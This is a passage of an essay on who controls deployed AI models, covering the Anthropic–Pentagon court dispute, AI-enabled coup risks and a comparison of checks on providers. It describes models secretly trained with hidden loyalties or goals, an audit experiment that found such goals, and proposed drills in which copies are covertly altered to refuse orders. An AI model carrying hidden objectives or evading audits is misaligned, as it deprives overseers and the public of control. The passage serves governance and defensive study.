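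The courts were therefore mostly concerned with different versions of Claude. Lin asked what Anthropic could do to the copy the Pentagon already had, and found that it could do nothing. The appeals court focused more on the copy the Pentagon would need next. AI improves so quickly that a model can fall far behind within a year, so a supplier that can't switch off the old version still has some leverage if it can withhold or change the new one. But this leverage works slowly, because the Pentagon could test a new version, reject it, and keep using the old one while it looked for another supplier. The Pentagon could not lose Claude in the middle of a battle, which was the danger Michael had emphasised.

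The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief on the government's side. The institute argued that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter critical technology can create an operational risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage. That risk is a good reason for an army to choose a different supplier, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many others. It is a weaker reason to label the company a national security risk, because the Pentagon could have ended the contract without that label.

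Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". On her reading, a contractor that openly enforces the terms of its contract isn't a supply chain risk. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and risking the label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, sets out her reasoning in detail.

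The judges in Washington and California also disagreed about the government's motive. The appeals court's majority thought the dates showed that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety throughout 2024 and 2025 without being punished, and that the Pentagon acted only when the negotiations failed. Henderson didn't need to decide this, because she thought the law didn't authorise the designation at all.

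On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

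If the ruling stands, the government will have more power over AI companies than they have over it. Anthropic could refuse to sell a model for certain uses, but it could not enforce that refusal on a copy it had already delivered. The government could threaten to exclude Anthropic from military work or compel it to supply the model, and three months later the government used a different law to make the company take Fable 5 offline.

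### Could control of AI help a few people seize power?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) describe a much larger danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. People who seize power have always needed others to cooperate, such as soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, so a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do most of these jobs, a leader would no longer need those people's consent.

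The paper describes three ways this could happen. The head of a state or company could openly replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to one person. Someone could secretly train a loyalty into models that the army and government then adopt. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, persuade or hack better than anyone who might resist.

The ability to change or revoke models could help with all three. A provider can give every hosted copy of a model new instructions at once, whereas a leader has to win over an army person by person. The provider can also withdraw its best model from everyone else, for reasons that sound responsible, and keep using it internally. Howard described a small version of this in objecting to Fable 5's limits.

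Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical about how quickly AI can give anyone such power. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) does not respond to the coup argument directly, but it distinguishes what a model can do from the power people get from it, which comes only when organisations adopt the model. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slow where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations need time to test new systems and change how they work. By this reasoning, a general would not hand over an army to a model just because it had passed some tests.

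The Pentagon dispute gives each side some support. Claude had reached classified military work within about two years after agencies first used it, which is fast for a government. But officials could still order its removal, a company could refuse a contract term, and judges could rule against the government. None of that would be possible if AI systems had already replaced the people involved.

The coup argument is therefore better as a warning about future systems than as a description of present ones. A coup doesn't have to be likely to justify precautions, since some are easy to take and would also have helped with Grok and Fable 5. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about concentrated power, which is partly why they oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies.

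### Which check stops which abuse

The table lists eight possible checks on a provider. Most delay an urgent safety correction only if the provider has to complete them before acting.

| Check | Abuse it works best against | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice | Secret limits | Almost none if notice can follow the change |
| Fixed versions | Unwanted changes to a model people have built on | The provider has to repair each version separately |
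| Change log | Changes that a provider denies or forgets | Minutes |
| Approval by several people | One employee acting alone | Minutes to hours |
| Outside audit | Hidden behaviour trained into a model | Days or weeks if it comes first |
| Appeal | Cutting off a customer for a bad reason | None if it comes afterwards, days or months if it comes first |
| Second supplier | Threatening to cut off a customer | None for the provider |
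| Holding one's own copy | Cut-offs and remote changes | The provider can't correct the copy unless its holder cooperates |

**Public notice** worked quickly against Fable 5's hidden limits, but the critics had large audiences and could act only because Anthropic had disclosed the limits in the system card. An on-screen notice when a limit applies would help more people than a paragraph in a long document. A provider can reasonably delay releasing details that would help an attacker get past a new classifier, while still announcing the change immediately.

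**Fixed versions** protect researchers and businesses from the kind of change that broke software built on GPT-4. They would not have helped with Fable 5's limits, which were there from the start. A version isn't fixed if the provider can still change its system prompt or classifiers, so a promise to keep it fixed has to cover those too. The provider would still need an exception for dangerous faults, and it could abuse that exception.

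**A change log** records who changed what and when. Goldman reports that developers complained earlier in 2026 that Anthropic had quietly changed Claude Code and made it perform worse. A public log would have let them compare the dates of the changes with when their problems began. However, a provider could publish one set of instructions and run another. Outsiders could check this with attestation, the hardware-signed proof used for encrypted weights.

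**Approval by several people** is the obvious remedy for xAI's problem in February and May 2025, but limiting who has access could work about as well. Suppose 200 employees can each change a chatbot's instructions alone, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of making an improper change in a given year. The chance of at least one improper change is about 63%. If a second person must approve every change and catches 90% of the improper ones, the chance falls to about 10%. Cutting the number of employees with access to 20, without a second approver, also lowers it to about 10%, and doesn't delay emergency changes as long as one of the 20 is on duty.

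The calculation assumes that the reviewer is free to refuse. If a chief executive orders the change, a reviewer who works for that executive may approve it. This check therefore protects a company from its employees much better than it protects the public from the company's leaders.

In an emergency, a company could let one person switch a model off, as O'Brien and colleagues recommend, but require a second person to confirm the decision within a few hours. Changes to what the model says about politics are rarely urgent, so the company could still require two people to approve them in advance.

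**Outside audits** can catch something that a company's leaders want to hide, but only if auditors have enough access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only send the model requests, like an ordinary customer, and failed. The test covered one model with one planted goal, but it suggests that an auditor with only a customer's access could miss a secret loyalty.

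An appeal is useful only if someone independent decides it. Cursor could ask OpenAI to reconsider, but OpenAI would be judging its own commercial decision. A contract could send such disputes to an outside arbitrator who could restore access for a transition period.

Courts are independent, but they can be slow. Lin gave Anthropic an early ruling on 26 March, about three weeks after the designation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. In April, the appeals court declined to suspend the other designation, calling the harm to Anthropic "relatively contained". Lin's final judgment came 177 days after the designation, and the Pentagon had given its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. A final victory at that point might have been too late for a smaller company without other customers.

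**A second supplier** weakens a provider's threat to cut off access, because the customer can switch. It can also defeat a restriction that most people would support. If one provider refuses to help with mass surveillance and another agrees, the first provider's refusal changes little.

**Having its own copy** of the model protected the Pentagon from a sudden cut-off, though it made repairs slower. But a private copy does not protect people who are affected by the model and don't control it. For example, if a police force uses its own copy to monitor protesters, the provider's inability to switch it off does not help the protesters.

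These checks work best together. In an emergency, a provider could act at once, log the change immediately, announce it within a day and let an outside body review it within a week. This would barely slow the provider down, but would make it much harder to disguise a commercial or political decision as a safety measure. A government that orders the provider to act faces no comparable check unless the law gives someone the power to overrule the order.

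### Trying the checks out

Companies could test their internal checks with drills in which a small team tries to add an odd but harmless instruction to a chatbot, such as to mention lighthouses whenever someone asks about the weather. The company would record whether reviewers blocked the instruction and, if they didn't, how long it took anyone to notice. In some drills, the request should appear to come from the chief executive, because that is when review by colleagues is most likely to fail.

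Researchers could test audits by repeating the hidden-goal experiment with many models and several levels of access. Some models should have political or personal loyalties and others should have nothing hidden, so that the tests also measure false alarms. The results would show how much access a law or contract needs to give an auditor.

A customer could test its backup supplier by disconnecting the main one for a day without warning its staff and measuring how much work they still complete. Some customers would probably find that software they wrote for the main model doesn't work with the backup.

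To see whether providers treat their rivals fairly, an independent body would need a record of every business customer they cut off, with the stated reason, the notice given and the result of any appeal. It could then compare rivals with other customers that broke the same rule. If rivals consistently lost access faster or for smaller breaches, the existing checks would not be working.

The Pentagon could run the most informative test itself. An independent laboratory would take several copies of a model and secretly train some to refuse orders or make mistakes in a particular wartime scenario. The Pentagon's testers would then examine all the copies as if they were new versions from a supplier. If the testers reliably found the altered copies, ordinary testing could address most of the appeals court's worry about the next version of Claude. If they missed many, the Pentagon would have the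 same reason to worry about every company that sells it AI models.
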